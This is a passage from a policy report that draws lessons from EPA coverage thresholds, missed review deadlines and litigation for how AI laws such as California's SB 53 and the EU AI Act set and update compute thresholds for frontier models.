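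Lists can grow quickly if additions don't depend on a fresh decision each time. The Toxics Release Inventory is a federal program under which companies report how much of certain chemicals they release. A 2019 defense statute put a first group of PFAS on the program's list and named four regulatory events that add others automatically. One is the completion of an official toxicity estimate, which led the EPA to add the compound PFHxS-Na from January 2026. That brought the number of PFAS on the list to 206, including nine added the year before, according to the National Law Review. By contrast, the hazardous air pollutant list contains none of the four PFAS that the states named in their petition.

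Part of the contrast comes from what each list requires. A company that handles a chemical on the Toxics Release Inventory has to count and report its releases, while one that emits a hazardous air pollutant may have to install expensive equipment. Likewise, a compute threshold that triggers only a short report should be easier to lower than one that triggers audits.

### The 100-ton and 250-ton thresholds

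Two Clean Air Act programs use tonnage to decide which facilities need permits. The first, from 1977, requires a company to get a permit before it builds or substantially modifies a large source of pollution, and to install the best available control technology. Bommasani and colleagues compare this program's 100-ton and 250-ton thresholds to AI thresholds. The second program, from 1990, requires an operating permit, reviewed every five years, for any facility that could emit 100 tons.

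Congress chose these numbers with pollutants such as sulfur dioxide in mind, and only a fairly large facility emits 100 tons of those. Burning fuel produces much more carbon dioxide than other pollutants, so an ordinary commercial building can emit more than 100 tons of it. This difference had no legal effect until the EPA limited greenhouse gases from cars. The agency concluded that the limits also made greenhouse gases regulated pollutants under the permit programs, starting January 2, 2011.

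EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010) estimated that applying the statutory thresholds to greenhouse gases would raise the number of facilities needing operating permits from about 15,000 to 6.1 million, and the number of construction permits from about 800 a year to about 82,000. In the agency's earlier analysis, more than 97 percent of the facilities newly needing operating permits were commercial or residential buildings. State and local agencies had said that, without more staff, a 40-fold increase in operating permits would lengthen the average wait for a permit from six months to ten years, and the EPA expected an increase of more than 400-fold.

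To avoid this, the EPA replaced the statutory thresholds for greenhouse gases with much higher ones. A facility would need a permit because of its greenhouse gases only if it could emit 100,000 tons a year, and a modification only if it added 75,000 tons. (The rule converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.) The agency compared several options:

| Greenhouse gas threshold | Facilities covered for the first time | Yearly cost to permit agencies | Share of greenhouse gases from all fixed sources |
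|---|---|---|---|
| None, only facilities that need permits anyway | 0 | $78 million | 65% |
| 100,000 tons, or 75,000 for modifications | 550 | $105 million | 67% |
| 50,000 tons | 3,500 | $147 million | 70% |
| 25,000 tons | 7,500 | $355 million | 75% |
| 100 or 250 tons, as in the statute | 6.1 million | $22.5 billion | 78% |

The statutory thresholds would have covered 11 percentage points more of the emissions than the EPA's choice did, at more than 200 times the cost. A few thousand facilities produce most of the pollution, so the EPA could move the threshold a long way without much changing the share of emissions covered. Before changing a threshold, a regulator with good data on training compute could publish a similar table showing how many developers each option would add and how many of the most capable models it would cover.

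The estimates also depended heavily on how the agency counted. State and local agencies expected about ten times as many construction permits under the statutory thresholds, based on what facilities actually emit. The EPA first estimated 140 times as many, because the statute counts what a facility could emit at full capacity. The agency assumed that a typical house could emit ten times what it actually does. The EPA doubled the estimate between the proposal and the final rule, after commenters persuaded it that it had missed many modifications. Rules for counting compute could change the reach of an AI law just as much, for instance if they began to include the compute used to answer questions.

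The EPA knew it was departing from the words of the statute and gave three legal arguments for doing so. First, courts don't apply a statute literally if the result would be absurd and contrary to what Congress wanted. Second, Congress can't have meant to order something impossible to administer. Third, an agency may carry out a large task in steps. The EPA therefore described the new thresholds as the start of a phase-in. It promised to consider lower thresholds by July 2012, to study the burden on smaller sources by 2015, and to exempt facilities below 50,000 tons until at least April 2016. In 2012, it decided not to lower the thresholds.

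Industry groups and several states sued, and in June 2014 the Supreme Court struck down the substitute thresholds in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion held that an agency may not rewrite clear statutory terms to suit its view of how the statute should work. He wrote that accepting the power the EPA claimed would "deal a severe blow to the Constitution's separation of powers" (quoted in Montgomery, Sawula and colleagues, 2014, *Supreme Court Limits USEPA's Greenhouse Gas Regulations*).

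The EPA and the majority agreed that applying the 100- and 250-ton thresholds to carbon dioxide would be absurd. The EPA assumed that greenhouse gases counted toward the thresholds and concluded that the numbers had to change, while the majority treated the numbers as fixed and concluded that greenhouse gases didn't count. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four justices who disagreed on this point, would have counted greenhouse gases but read an unwritten exception for small facilities into the statute. His approach would have given nearly the same result as the EPA's rule without letting an agency replace Congress's numbers with its own.

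The Court left most of the program's practical effect standing. If a facility needs a construction permit anyway because of its other pollutants, the EPA can still require it to use the best available technology for greenhouse gases. Seven justices agreed on this. Scalia explained that the agency would be "moderately increasing the demands" on companies it already regulated, according to the ABA Journal, rather than reaching millions of new ones. Foley Hoag's *83% of a Loaf Is Better Than None* puts the share of greenhouse gas emissions the EPA can still regulate at 83 percent, higher than the 65 percent in the agency's own 2010 table. The Center for Progressive Reform estimated that the ruling freed only about 3 percent of significant sources from the construction permit program. The agency's table also shows a small loss, 2 percentage points of emissions.

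Some companies had obtained construction permits between July 2011 and June 2014 only because of their greenhouse gases, and under the EPA's regulations those permits stayed in force after the ruling until someone rescinded them. The agency promised not to enforce the greenhouse gas conditions. Almost a year after the ruling, the EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Permitting for Greenhouse Gases* (2015) created a procedure for companies to request rescission. Companies that had complied in good faith had spent money meeting requirements that the Court found had never applied to them.

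For AI, the case shows that an agency can do little about a number in a statute unless the legislature has expressly let the agency change it. Suppose that in 2029 hundreds of ordinary models exceed 10^26 operations and a state agency wants to excuse most of them. If the state's law resembles SB 53, the agency would be in the EPA's position, made harder because the Supreme Court has since given federal agencies less room to interpret their statutes. State courts follow their own rules on agency power, but they too are unlikely to let an agency replace an explicit figure. The final version of SB 1047 and the EU AI Act both avoided the problem by expressly letting an executive body change the threshold.

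Congress could have corrected the tonnage thresholds at any time but didn't. Carlson and Burtraw point out that it has significantly amended the Clean Air Act only twice since 1970, and not since 1990. Legislators who put a number in an AI statute because they expect the legislature to update it are assuming that it will be more active than Congress has been on the Clean Air Act.

### Coverage by agency finding

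A statute can also make coverage depend on whether an agency finds something dangerous. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit any pollutant from new cars that the agency judges contributes to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. Congress set the standard of danger, and the EPA applies it to substances that Congress may never have considered.

For years the EPA maintained that greenhouse gases weren't pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Massachusetts and others sued, and in April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that the gases were pollutants. According to the agency's fact sheet on the Tailoring Rule, the Court required the EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases from new vehicles endanger the public, or whether the science was too uncertain to say. The George W. Bush administration never made a finding of endangerment. President Obama's EPA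 made one on December 7, 2009, 32 months after the ruling.

The endangerment finding placed no duties on anyone by itself, but it was a precondition for the limits on cars, which led to permit requirements for factories and power plants. That is why the EPA had to deal with 6.1 million facilities so soon after making a decision about vehicles. AI laws could have similar knock-on effects if legislators attach new duties to an existing definition. If a later statute on liability or exports borrowed California's term "frontier developer", changing the definition to improve safety reporting would also change who could be sued or who needed an export license.

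Over the following years, the EPA used the Act to limit greenhouse gases from cars, power plants and the oil and gas industry. In February 2026, under President Trump, the agency repealed the endangerment finding. Chemnick (2026) writes in *Why the Clean Air Act was never a 'good fit' for climate* that the federal government will lose its main tool for limiting climate pollution if the repeal survives legal challenges. A pollutant on the statutory list of hazardous substances can be removed only if Congress acts or the EPA finds enough data on that substance to justify removing it. By contrast, the EPA brought six greenhouse gases under the Act with a single decision, the endangerment finding, and removed all six by repealing it.

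The agency also used the finding less than it could have. David Bookbinder, one of the lawyers behind the 2007 case, told Chemnick that both the Obama and Biden administrations avoided cement, steel and refineries, presumably for political reasons. So giving a regulator the power to cover dangerous models doesn't ensure that it will, even under a government that favors regulation.

The law professor Richard Lazarus identifies another weakness in the Act. It lets the EPA regulate pollutants it doesn't mention but contains no program designed for them. Congress wrote most of its programs for local and regional pollution from particular facilities, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever a company releases it. Lawyers on the winning side in 2007 expected the ruling to push Congress to pass a climate law better suited to the problem. The House passed such a bill in June 2009,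 but the Senate never voted on it. An AI regulator that used a finding to cover small distilled models could have the same problem, because the duties in today's laws were written for large companies with safety staff.

A finding would still be useful where compute is a poor guide to danger. The European Commission's power to designate models works this way, one model at a time. A finding about a class of models, such as all models above some level of skill in virology, would cover more models with less work on each. But a later government could end that coverage by withdrawing a single decision.

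### "Waters of the United States"

Vague statutory phrases have produced some of the least stable coverage in environmental law. The Clean Water Act of 1972 applies to "the waters of the United States" but doesn't say which waters those are. Large rivers are clearly included, so the disputes concern wetlands, ditches and streams that flow for only part of the year. The EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers issued new definitions in 2015, 2020 and January 2023. In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act covers wetlands only if they have a continuous surface connection to covered waters. The agencies changed their definition again that summer and proposed another in November 2025.

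Under those definitions, a landowner with a wet field could start and stop needing a permit several times in a decade without changing anything on the land. So coverage doesn't always change less often than standards. Named substances and explicit numbers have hardly changed, while the meaning of a phrase with no number has changed with each administration and with court rulings. If a statute regulated "frontier models" without defining the term further, its coverage would probably change in the same way.

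### Coverage by novelty

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applies some of its strictest rules to chemicals because they are new. The EPA keeps an inventory of chemicals that companies make or have made in the US, and any chemical not on it counts as a "new chemical substance". A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts to make one, and since 2016 the EPA has had to reach a decision on the chemical's risks before production can begin. Once production starts, the chemical is added to the inventory and no longer counts as new for any company.

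This definition works without anyone predicting which chemicals will turn out to be dangerous, and it never needs a new number. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that AI legislators consider a similar approach, which it calls an epistemic element. The law would separate models that regulators understand well from those that they understand poorly and that may pose unfamiliar risks. A model would drop out of the frontier category as regulators learned more about its abilities. The 10^26 threshold of 2023, set above any known model, served partly as a stand-in for this idea.

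Novelty is a good test for tracking the leaders, but it's a poor way to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, since a model that regulators have studied thoroughly can still be dangerous. A law that used novelty would need separate rules for known dangers, and the history of the chemicals law shows that weak rules can leave those dangers in place for decades. The first inventory contained about 62,000 chemicals that were already on the market, and the EPA hadn't judged whether they were safe. The agency tried to ban most uses of one of them, asbestos, in 1989, lost in court in 1991, and didn't ban the last type still in commercial use until 2024.

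AI models are also harder to inventory. A chemical has the same structure whoever makes it, so an official can look it up. Every newly trained or fine-tuned model differs from all earlier ones, so a strict test of novelty would cover all of them. *Legal Considerations* concludes that a legislature would have to either use a proxy for whether a model is unknown or authorize a regulator to sort models by a set procedure. The regulator could, for instance, treat a model as known if it did no better than already examined models on a fixed set of tests. A developer would have those results only after training, so the law would still need a measure such as compute to decide who must notify the regulator before training.

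## Whether agencies finish reviews on time, and what holds them back

A review deadline helps only if the agency meets it, and the EPA usually hasn't. Its own auditors and outside researchers have counted the missed deadlines, mostly under the Clean Air Act.

### Toxic air standards

The most detailed count of overdue reviews covers the toxic air pollutants regulated under section 112, for which the EPA must review each industry's standard at least every eight years. The EPA's Office of Inspector General, an independent watchdog inside the agency, used the agency's internal tracking spreadsheet to calculate how long each of 169 industries had gone without a review (Chuong, Drzewiecki and colleagues, 2022, *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk*). On November 1, 2021, 93 of the industries had overdue reviews, and 42 of those were at least five years late.

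| Industries | Number | Overdue | Overdue by five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict standards, first risk and technology review not yet done | 16 | 14 | 7 |
| Strict standards, first review done, later technology reviews due | 101 | 35 | 9 |
| Looser standards for smaller emitters | 50 | 44 | 26 |

(The table leaves out two industries that no longer had any plants to regulate.)

The 93 reviews listed in the audit's appendices were already 4.7 years late on average, and the EPA hadn't finished any of them. It hadn't started 65, and it had started 25 of the other 28 only because of court orders, settlements or an earlier recommendation from the Inspector General.

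The EPA was late in reviewing standards for 88 percent of the industries with looser standards and 42 percent of the rest. An AI regulator that followed this pattern would keep its rules for the famous developers fairly current but neglect to review whether the law should now cover smaller ones.

To review 169 industries every eight years, the EPA would have to finish about 21 reviews a year. From 2015 to November 2021, it finished first reviews for 55 industries, or about eight a year. At that rate, it would have fallen behind even without unusual setbacks.

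The audit's total appears to be the latest public figure, but its list of due dates allows a rough update. Reviews of another 29 industries came due between November 2021 and December 2026. If the EPA kept finishing about eight reviews a year, it would have completed about 41 in that time, leaving about 80 industries overdue today. The backlog would then grow again, with 31 industries coming due in 2028 alone, because the agency finished an unusually large number of reviews in 2020, nearly all under court deadlines.

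The EPA's plans address only part of the backlog. In *Environmental Programs and Management* (2026), a chapter of its budget request for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the agency gives priority to eight industries whose reviews are overdue and for which courts have set deadlines. It also expects to propose or finish more than 25 rules on toxic air pollutants during the year. Some of those rules reconsider existing standards, so the EPA could meet that target and still leave most of the backlog.

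### A count of more than 1,000 deadlines

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation, published a broader count in *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*. It covers more than 1,000 deadlines in all the major Clean Air Act programs for factories, power plants and other fixed sources of pollution. The EPA missed 84 percent of these deadlines, by an average of 4.3 years. On average, industry-wide standards were 7.8 years late, and decisions on states' plans for meeting the national air limits were 1.9 years late.

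*EPA's Missed Deadlines Causing Widespread Dysfunction* (2016), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, updates a 2013 count of more than 300 deadlines and adds the state plans. The institute wants Congress to use the EPA's budget to force the agency back to its mandatory duties and away from climate rules. That gives it a reason to make the record look bad, so its numbers are worth checking against official ones.

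The audit found overdue reviews for 93 of 169 industries, or 55 percent. This is lower than the institute's figure because the auditors counted only reviews that were still unfinished on a particular day, whereas the institute also counted those that the EPA had finished late. According to the audit, the EPA finished 54 of its 55 first reviews under a court order or a court-approved settlement, which plaintiffs can normally obtain only after the agency has missed a deadline. Adding those 54 to the 93 overdue reviews gives 147 late reviews among 169 industries, or 87 percent, which is close to the institute's figure.

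The EPA's own data also support the finding on state plans. The agency has 12 months to act on a plan once it is complete. According to its *FY 2027 Performance Goals* (2026), it was late on 427 plans on October 1, 2025, and aims to deal with 36 percent of them by September 2027.

### Intervals from 90 days to 15 years

Despite the five-year review cycle for common air pollutants, the EPA set new ozone limits only in 1979, 1997, 2008 and 2015, with gaps of 18, 11 and 7 years. It set new limits for fine particles in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2024. The current carbon monoxide limit dates from 1971, and the current nitrogen dioxide limit dates from 2010. The agency is now reviewing the nitrogen dioxide limit on a schedule set by a court settlement.

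These gaps overstate the delays somewhat, because the EPA can finish a review without changing the limit, as it did for fine particles in December 2020. But even that review ended eight years after the EPA had set the limit.

Chemical reviews run late too. In December 2019 the EPA chose 20 chemicals already on the market for full risk evaluations. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires it to finish these within three and a half years, so all 20 were due by mid-2023 at the latest. The agency later agreed in a settlement to finish them by December 2026. It completed three in fiscal 2025 and planned seven for fiscal 2026, which left ten for the last three months before the new deadline.

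The law gives the EPA 90 days to review a new chemical. In 2023 the Inspector General found that the agency was missing this deadline for lack of staff. Congress had increased the workload about fivefold in 2016 by requiring a decision on every new chemical, and staffing had not kept pace. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the EPA completed 165 of these reviews in fiscal 2024 and 135 in fiscal 2025, when the backlog grew by 19. A company can't start production until the EPA decides, so delays hurt businesses and give them good reason to complain, but their complaints haven't made the agency meet its deadline.

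The EPA has 15 years to reconsider each pesticide it has approved. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) says that 799 pesticide cases are due for review by the end of September 2026 and that the agency is behind. In fiscal 2025, the agency made four final decisions on conventional pesticides.

Water pollution rules have also fallen behind schedule. Legis1 reports that the EPA rescheduled a proposed rule for makers of organic chemicals and plastics to July 2026, and that proposals for metal finishers and landfills are due later.

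The EPA has missed deadlines of 90 days, one year, five years, eight years and 15 years. A longer interval means an agency has fewer reviews to do each year, but it doesn't ensure that the agency finishes them on time. If a legislature gives an AI regulator two years instead of one, the review may come later and still be overdue.

### What the delays cost

Neither the auditors nor the institute recorded how often a finished review led to a different standard, so the harm from late reviews has to be judged from individual cases. In some cases it was large. The ethylene oxide rule, for example, came ten years late, and the EPA expected it to remove most of the sterilizers' emissions.

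Another case involves the hundred or more facilities that burn hazardous waste and emit arsenic, lead, mercury and other toxic substances. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts the history in *Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League v. Regan* (2024). The EPA issued its first standards for some of these facilities in 1999, and an appeals court struck them down in 2001. The agency wrote new standards in 2005 and revised them in 2008. In 2009, facing another lawsuit, it agreed to reconsider both versions. A full review was due by October 2016 at the latest. In December 2024 the EPA had still not issued new standards, so the facilities were operating under the rules it had agreed to reconsider in 2009.

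The EPA started preparing that review in the fall of 2022. It then found that the facilities probably emitted pollutants on the statutory list for which it had never set limits. The law requires it to add the missing limits. If the EPA had done the review on time, it would probably have found the gap at least six years sooner. An overdue review of an AI coverage definition could do similar damage, because nobody would be officially looking for the dangerous models the definition misses.

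Agencies can also leave new science unused for years. The EPA classified chloroprene, a chemical used to make synthetic rubber, as a likely carcinogen in 2010, and ethylene oxide as a carcinogen in 2016. According to the Inspector General, by May 2021 it had not done new reviews for most of the industries that emit either chemical. Its review of the standards for dry cleaners had been overdue since July 2014, even though most dry cleaners use a solvent that the agency considers a likely carcinogen.

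Other delays do no harm. The EPA was more than ten years late with its reviews of the standards for spandex and semiconductor factories, and a court had ordered it to finish the reviews. The EPA and the groups that had sued it then agreed to drop both, because no factory in the country was still subject to the standards.

Late reviews do the most harm where the facts have changed since the last review. In some industries, pollution controls and the science may change little in eight years, but a compute threshold goes out of date much faster.

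### Why the reviews run late

The EPA divides a combined risk and technology review into nine phases. The auditors' estimates of how long these phases take are grouped here into five stages.

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Forming a team and collecting information | 5–33 |
| Analyzing the data, the risks and the technology | 5–10 |
| Drafting the proposed rule, with internal and White House review | 12–15 |
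| Taking public comments and answering them | 6–8 |
| Preparing the final rule | 6–8 |
| **Total** | **34–74** |

Information gathering varies most, because the agency sometimes has the data it needs and sometimes has to request them. For the facilities that burn hazardous waste, the EPA sent two surveys to nine companies and other organizations. It used the first to request any emissions data they already had and the second to require new tests. In July 2023, nine months after the lawsuit began, an EPA official estimated that the agency needed at least 37 more months to finish. A year later the EPA proposed a separate rule on electronic reporting, partly to get future data in a form it could readily use. The court gave the agency until December 31, 2025, to issue the final rule for the hazardous waste facilities.

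Staff numbers explain much of the rest. If the EPA started 21 combined reviews a year and each took 34 to 74 months, it would have between 60 and 130 under way at any time. In fiscal 2020 it had the equivalent of 53 full-time employees for this work, less than one per review. They also had to handle petitions to reconsider finished rules. A technology review alone takes less time than a combined one, so the real staff shortfall was smaller but still large.

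The following year the staff fell slightly, to 51.5, while the budget for the work fell by 46 percent, from $6.657 million to $3.567 million. The budget matters as well as the headcount because the reviews often depend on outside contractors.

EPA staff told the auditors that reviews ran late because of the volume of work, litigation, a lack of resources and the competing priorities of each administration. The Competitive Enterprise Institute blames priorities almost entirely. It looked at 15 years of EPA budgets and found that the agency gave growing weight to climate change and never made timely reviews a priority. It adds that the agency never asked Congress to relax the deadlines.

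Both explanations are partly right. Fifty-three people could not have kept up with the schedule, whatever their priorities. But the EPA had 16,155 employees before it cut its workforce in 2025, and its leaders could have assigned more of them to the reviews. The institute is less convincing when it describes climate rules as largely a matter of choice, since the Supreme Court had required the EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases endangered the public.

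A change of priorities doesn't necessarily free staff for overdue reviews. The present administration has little interest in climate rules, but its air toxics program now prioritizes reviews with court deadlines and the administration's own projects, including reconsiderations of existing standards. Staff who rewrite recent rules have less time for old ones that nobody has reviewed.

The auditors also criticized the EPA for never having worked out how many people it would need to meet its deadlines. The agency promised an estimate by the end of 2023 and a strategy for the backlog a year later, but it would not commit to carrying out the strategy without more money. The Inspector General considered both dates too late.

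The EPA is often slow to act on its inspector general's recommendations. The Office of Inspector General's *Compendium of Open Recommendations* (2025) lists 78 that the EPA had accepted but not completed by May 2025. Of these, 43 had taken or were due to take at least three years.

### Staff and budgets in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the EPA announced that it was reducing its workforce by nearly 23 percent, to 12,448. It also closed its research office and moved scientists from it to the offices that write rules. That could help with reviews if the scientists work on them. But the Inspector General warned in May 2026 that the agency was losing technical knowledge that takes years to rebuild, and again urged it to analyze what staff it needs. The Inspector General's office had criticized the EPA's methods for setting staff levels as early as 2010.

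Federal Stationary Source Regulations, the budget program that pays for the toxic air reviews, also covers several other kinds of air rule, so its figures are not comparable with the 53 staff in the audit. It had $30.0 million and an estimated 128.5 full-time staff in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $24.8 million and 119.9 staff, cuts of 17 and 7 percent. The program has also taken on new work, because Congress stopped funding a neighboring program on atmospheric protection and the EPA divided that program's legal duties among the remaining programs. The defunded program had used the equivalent of 225 full-time staff in 2025.

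Budget requests are a poor guide to what Congress will provide. For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed cutting the EPA's whole budget by 54.4 percent, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025), a report critical of the agency's leadership. Congress cut it by 4 percent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. For fiscal 2027, the White House asked for $4.2 billion, less than half of the $8.8 billion Congress had approved the year before (Just Climate, *Fact Sheet Budget FY 2027*, 2026).

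The EPA lost almost a quarter of its staff even though Congress declined to make deep cuts to its budget at around the same time. Legislators who want an AI regulator to finish its reviews on time can't rely on funding alone, because the executive branch decides how many people the regulator employs and what they work on.

### A smaller task for AI regulators

Revising a compute threshold is much less work than writing an emission standard. The EPA had 169 industries to review, while California's Department of Technology has three definitions. Reviewing those definitions doesn't require testing smokestacks or modeling cancer risks around individual plants. Epoch AI's researchers have already done much of the analysis from public information. A few good analysts could probably produce a useful recommendation every year.

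But most of that saving comes in the first two stages of the EPA's process. The other three take 24 to 31 months, even when the agency has all the data and has finished the analysis. A proposal to change one number would be shorter and quicker to draft. The regulator would still have to publish it, answer comments and defend the result, and a company the new number would cover has good reason to contest it. The EPA now uses AI to sort and summarize public comments, which used to take months and often required outside contractors. But that helps with only one stage, and companies can use AI to write longer comments too.

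Agencies also neglect small tasks, which are easy to postpone when the agency faces no consequences for delay. The EPA has added only one substance to its list of hazardous air pollutants since 1990, and the Commerce Department never finished its reporting rule under the 2023 executive order on AI.

The difficult part of revising an AI threshold is judging what the evidence means. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ widely, so a regulator needs people who understand why, and preferably private data that would narrow the range. The possible AI regulators differ far more in their access to those data than in the difficulty of the task they would face.

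### The bodies that would do the work

California's Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's computer systems, has a clear duty to conduct an annual review but little access to evidence. The clause that assigns this duty provides no staff, money, or power to demand information from developers. The department has had to rely on public comments, which left out confidential data.

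Developers give the state some relevant information by reporting serious safety incidents and summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company. But the California Department of Technology directs them to send those reports to a different body, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The legislature could improve the department's advice at little cost by giving it access to those reports and requiring developers to tell it, in confidence, how much compute they use. The department would also need to hire or borrow a few people who have trained large models, because experience running government computer systems is of limited help in judging how quickly training methods improve.

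The European Commission is in a much stronger position. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the training process, including the computing resources used, and to give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Some open-source developers are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk. The Commission can also ask for further information and test models itself. It can therefore investigate models below the compute threshold, which a regulator has to do to find out whether the threshold is too high.

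The Commission can draw on technical advice from its in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, and from its panel of independent scientists. But the AI Office also has to enforce the Act, and a review with no set date competes with more urgent work. The EPA's staff struggled to fit reviews around urgent work even when the reviews had fixed dates, so the AI Office is likely to leave an undated review until last whenever it is busy.

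The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, was set up to test advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers, so it knows more about current models than most government bodies do. But it has no authority over coverage definitions, because Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law containing one for it to update. Developers can also leave the agreements if they dislike how the government uses what it learns. If Congress does pass such a law, the center would be a natural source of advice, provided the law makes developers' reporting compulsory.

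New York put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurance companies. Bank supervisors are used to handling confidential records and examining companies that know more than they do. Those skills would help the office check a developer's claims about its spending or compute, but not determine how much compute a dangerous model needs. For that analysis, the office would have to recruit technical staff or rely on California, Brussels or outside researchers.

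New York's Department of Financial Services has long charged the companies it supervises for the cost of supervision. Charging AI developers the same way would make a regulator less dependent on the yearly budget, but wouldn't guarantee timely reviews. Pesticide companies pay fees that help fund the EPA's registration work, yet the agency still falls behind on reviewing pesticides it approved years ago.

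## Litigation, court doctrine and political reversal

When the EPA has finished an overdue review, it has usually done so because somebody sued. Lawsuits over missed deadlines speed an agency up, but other lawsuits can delay or cancel a rule after the agency issues it, and a new administration can loosen it. A legislature that lets an agency update a coverage definition therefore needs to plan for lawsuits and changes of government.

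### Suing an agency that is late

Seven major environmental statutes let citizens sue the EPA for missing a deadline, according to *Environmental Litigation* (2014), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency. The plaintiff first sends the EPA a notice identifying the overdue duty, and can file a complaint 60 days later. The EPA rarely has a defense because the statutory deadline has passed, so the two sides usually negotiate a new date. They can record it in a settlement agreement, which pauses the suit and lets the plaintiff revive it if the EPA is late again. They can also use a consent decree, which is a court order, so the EPA can be held in contempt for breaking it. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must invite public comments on a draft settlement at least 30 days before it becomes final.

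If the two sides can't agree on a date, a judge sets one. In the case about facilities that burn hazardous waste, environmental groups sued in October 2022, six years after the review was due. The EPA admitted that it was late and asked for time until August 14, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied a test under which an agency seeking more time must show that it can't possibly finish sooner. The EPA argued that its staff were busy with dozens of other rules, but the judge replied that agencies commonly move staff in response to court orders. He cut the time for the last four stages from 16 months to 10 and set a deadline of December 31, 2025.

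The EPA missed that date too, finishing the rule on May 29, 2026. That was more than 43 months after the groups sued, but 11 weeks before the date the agency had originally requested. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants From Hazardous Waste Combustors* (2026) kept the existing limits and added standards for hydrogen fluoride and hydrogen cyanide. The affected facilities already met the new limits, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Set New Emission Standards for Hazardous Waste Combustors* (2026). A deadline suit can therefore produce a decision that changes very little.

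Even so, these suits affect whether reviews happen. GAO reports that the EPA had no regular cycle for reviewing the national limits on common air pollutants before 2003. It then faced four deadline suits, and by April 2012 it had reviewed the limits for all six pollutants. By October 2014 it had also finished 28 risk and technology reviews of toxic air standards, 27 of them after deadline suits. But the suits often come late. The settlements that preceded nine major rules were reached between 10 months and more than 23 years after the statutory deadline.

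Current AI laws give people fewer grounds to sue. SB 53 creates no special right to sue over a late recommendation. A California court can order an official to perform a clear legal duty, so it could probably make the Department of Technology deliver an overdue report. But it couldn't make the legislature act on the report.

Under EU law, a plaintiff can sue the Commission for failing to act if it does nothing for two months after the plaintiff calls on it to act. Sweden used this procedure after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for criteria defining which chemicals disrupt hormones. The EU's General Court ruled for Sweden in December 2015, and the Commission adopted the criteria for biocides in 2017. The case closely resembles a dispute over a compute threshold because it concerned a definition that the Commission had to supply by delegated act. But the AI Act sets no date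 for reviewing the threshold, and a plaintiff would first have to prove that a change had become necessary.

A US federal AI statute would face another problem, because federal courts hear cases only from plaintiffs who can show a concrete injury. Someone who lives near a factory can show that they breathe its pollution, but someone worried about a dangerous model that the law misses would have trouble showing that it was about to harm them in particular. A covered developer might have a better case if a competitor had lower costs because the law didn't cover it.

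### The "sue and settle" dispute

Critics of deadline suits argue that the suits let private groups set the government's agenda. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA’s Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence* describes "sue and settle" as a practice by which the EPA advances the aims of environmental groups. Yeatman (2014) argues more carefully that Congress has given the EPA more duties with deadlines than the agency has money to perform, so whoever sues decides which duties come first. Yeatman adds that national environmental organizations file virtually all the suits.

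Settlements can also affect people who had no part in them. Grossman, who testified to a congressional subcommittee during the Obama administration, warned that an outgoing administration could use settlements to bind its successor. A paper from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, describes how the EPA replaced some states' air plans with federal ones. The EPA said it couldn't have reviewed the plan New Mexico submitted in July 2011 by the dates in a consent decree. Yet the EPA and the plaintiffs repeatedly agreed to extend the EPA's deadlines for writing federal plans.

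The Center for Progressive Reform's *GAO Debunks Republicans Sue and Settle Myth* replies that the settlements only schedule rules that Congress had already required. GAO's findings largely support this. Of the 32 major rules the EPA issued between May 2008 and June 2013, nine followed such settlements, none of which dictated a rule's content. A 1986 Justice Department policy restricts settlements that turn an agency's choice into a duty, and officials knew of only one exception for the EPA.

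But GAO's conclusion that the suits have a limited effect on priorities rests largely on what EPA officials told its auditors. The same officials said that most of the resources for risk and technology reviews were going toward a single 2011 settlement covering 27 standards. When an agency will never clear its backlog, the order of its work largely determines which rules exist, so Yeatman has a point. His objection matters much less for an AI regulator with two or three definitions to review, because plaintiffs would have little to reorder.

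### Challenging a finished rule

Opponents of a new rule can ask a court to review it. For most national rules under the Clean Air Act, they must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of publication, and they can generally raise only objections that somebody made during the comment period. The EPA published the hazardous waste rule on June 3, 2026, and the deadline for challenging it was August 3.

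The challengers can also ask for a stay, which suspends the rule while the case continues. They normally have to show that they are likely to win and that, without a stay, they would suffer harm that a later victory couldn't repair. If the court finds the rule unlawful, it can vacate the rule, which cancels it and usually restores the previous one. The court can instead remand the rule to the agency for more work and leave it in force in the meantime.

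Legal challenges often take years. The D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's March 2024 fine-particle rule about 27 months after the agency issued it. According to the District Court, opponents challenged the 2005 hazardous waste standards that December, and the case ended in a remand in August 2009. More than sixteen years later, the EPA still hadn't responded, according to a Sierra Club petition asking the court to order a response.

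The court's choice of remedy would matter a great deal for a coverage definition. Suppose a regulator lowers a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 and a newly covered developer sues. If the court grants a stay, the developer has no duties under the law until the case ends. Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, after a two-year case, the 10^25 threshold would be a hundred times too high to cover the same capabilities. If the court leaves the threshold in force, the developer may pay for audits that the law never required. Starting with reporting duties and adding expensive ones only after the case ends would reduce the harm from either mistake.

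### Whether courts and procedure slow rulemaking

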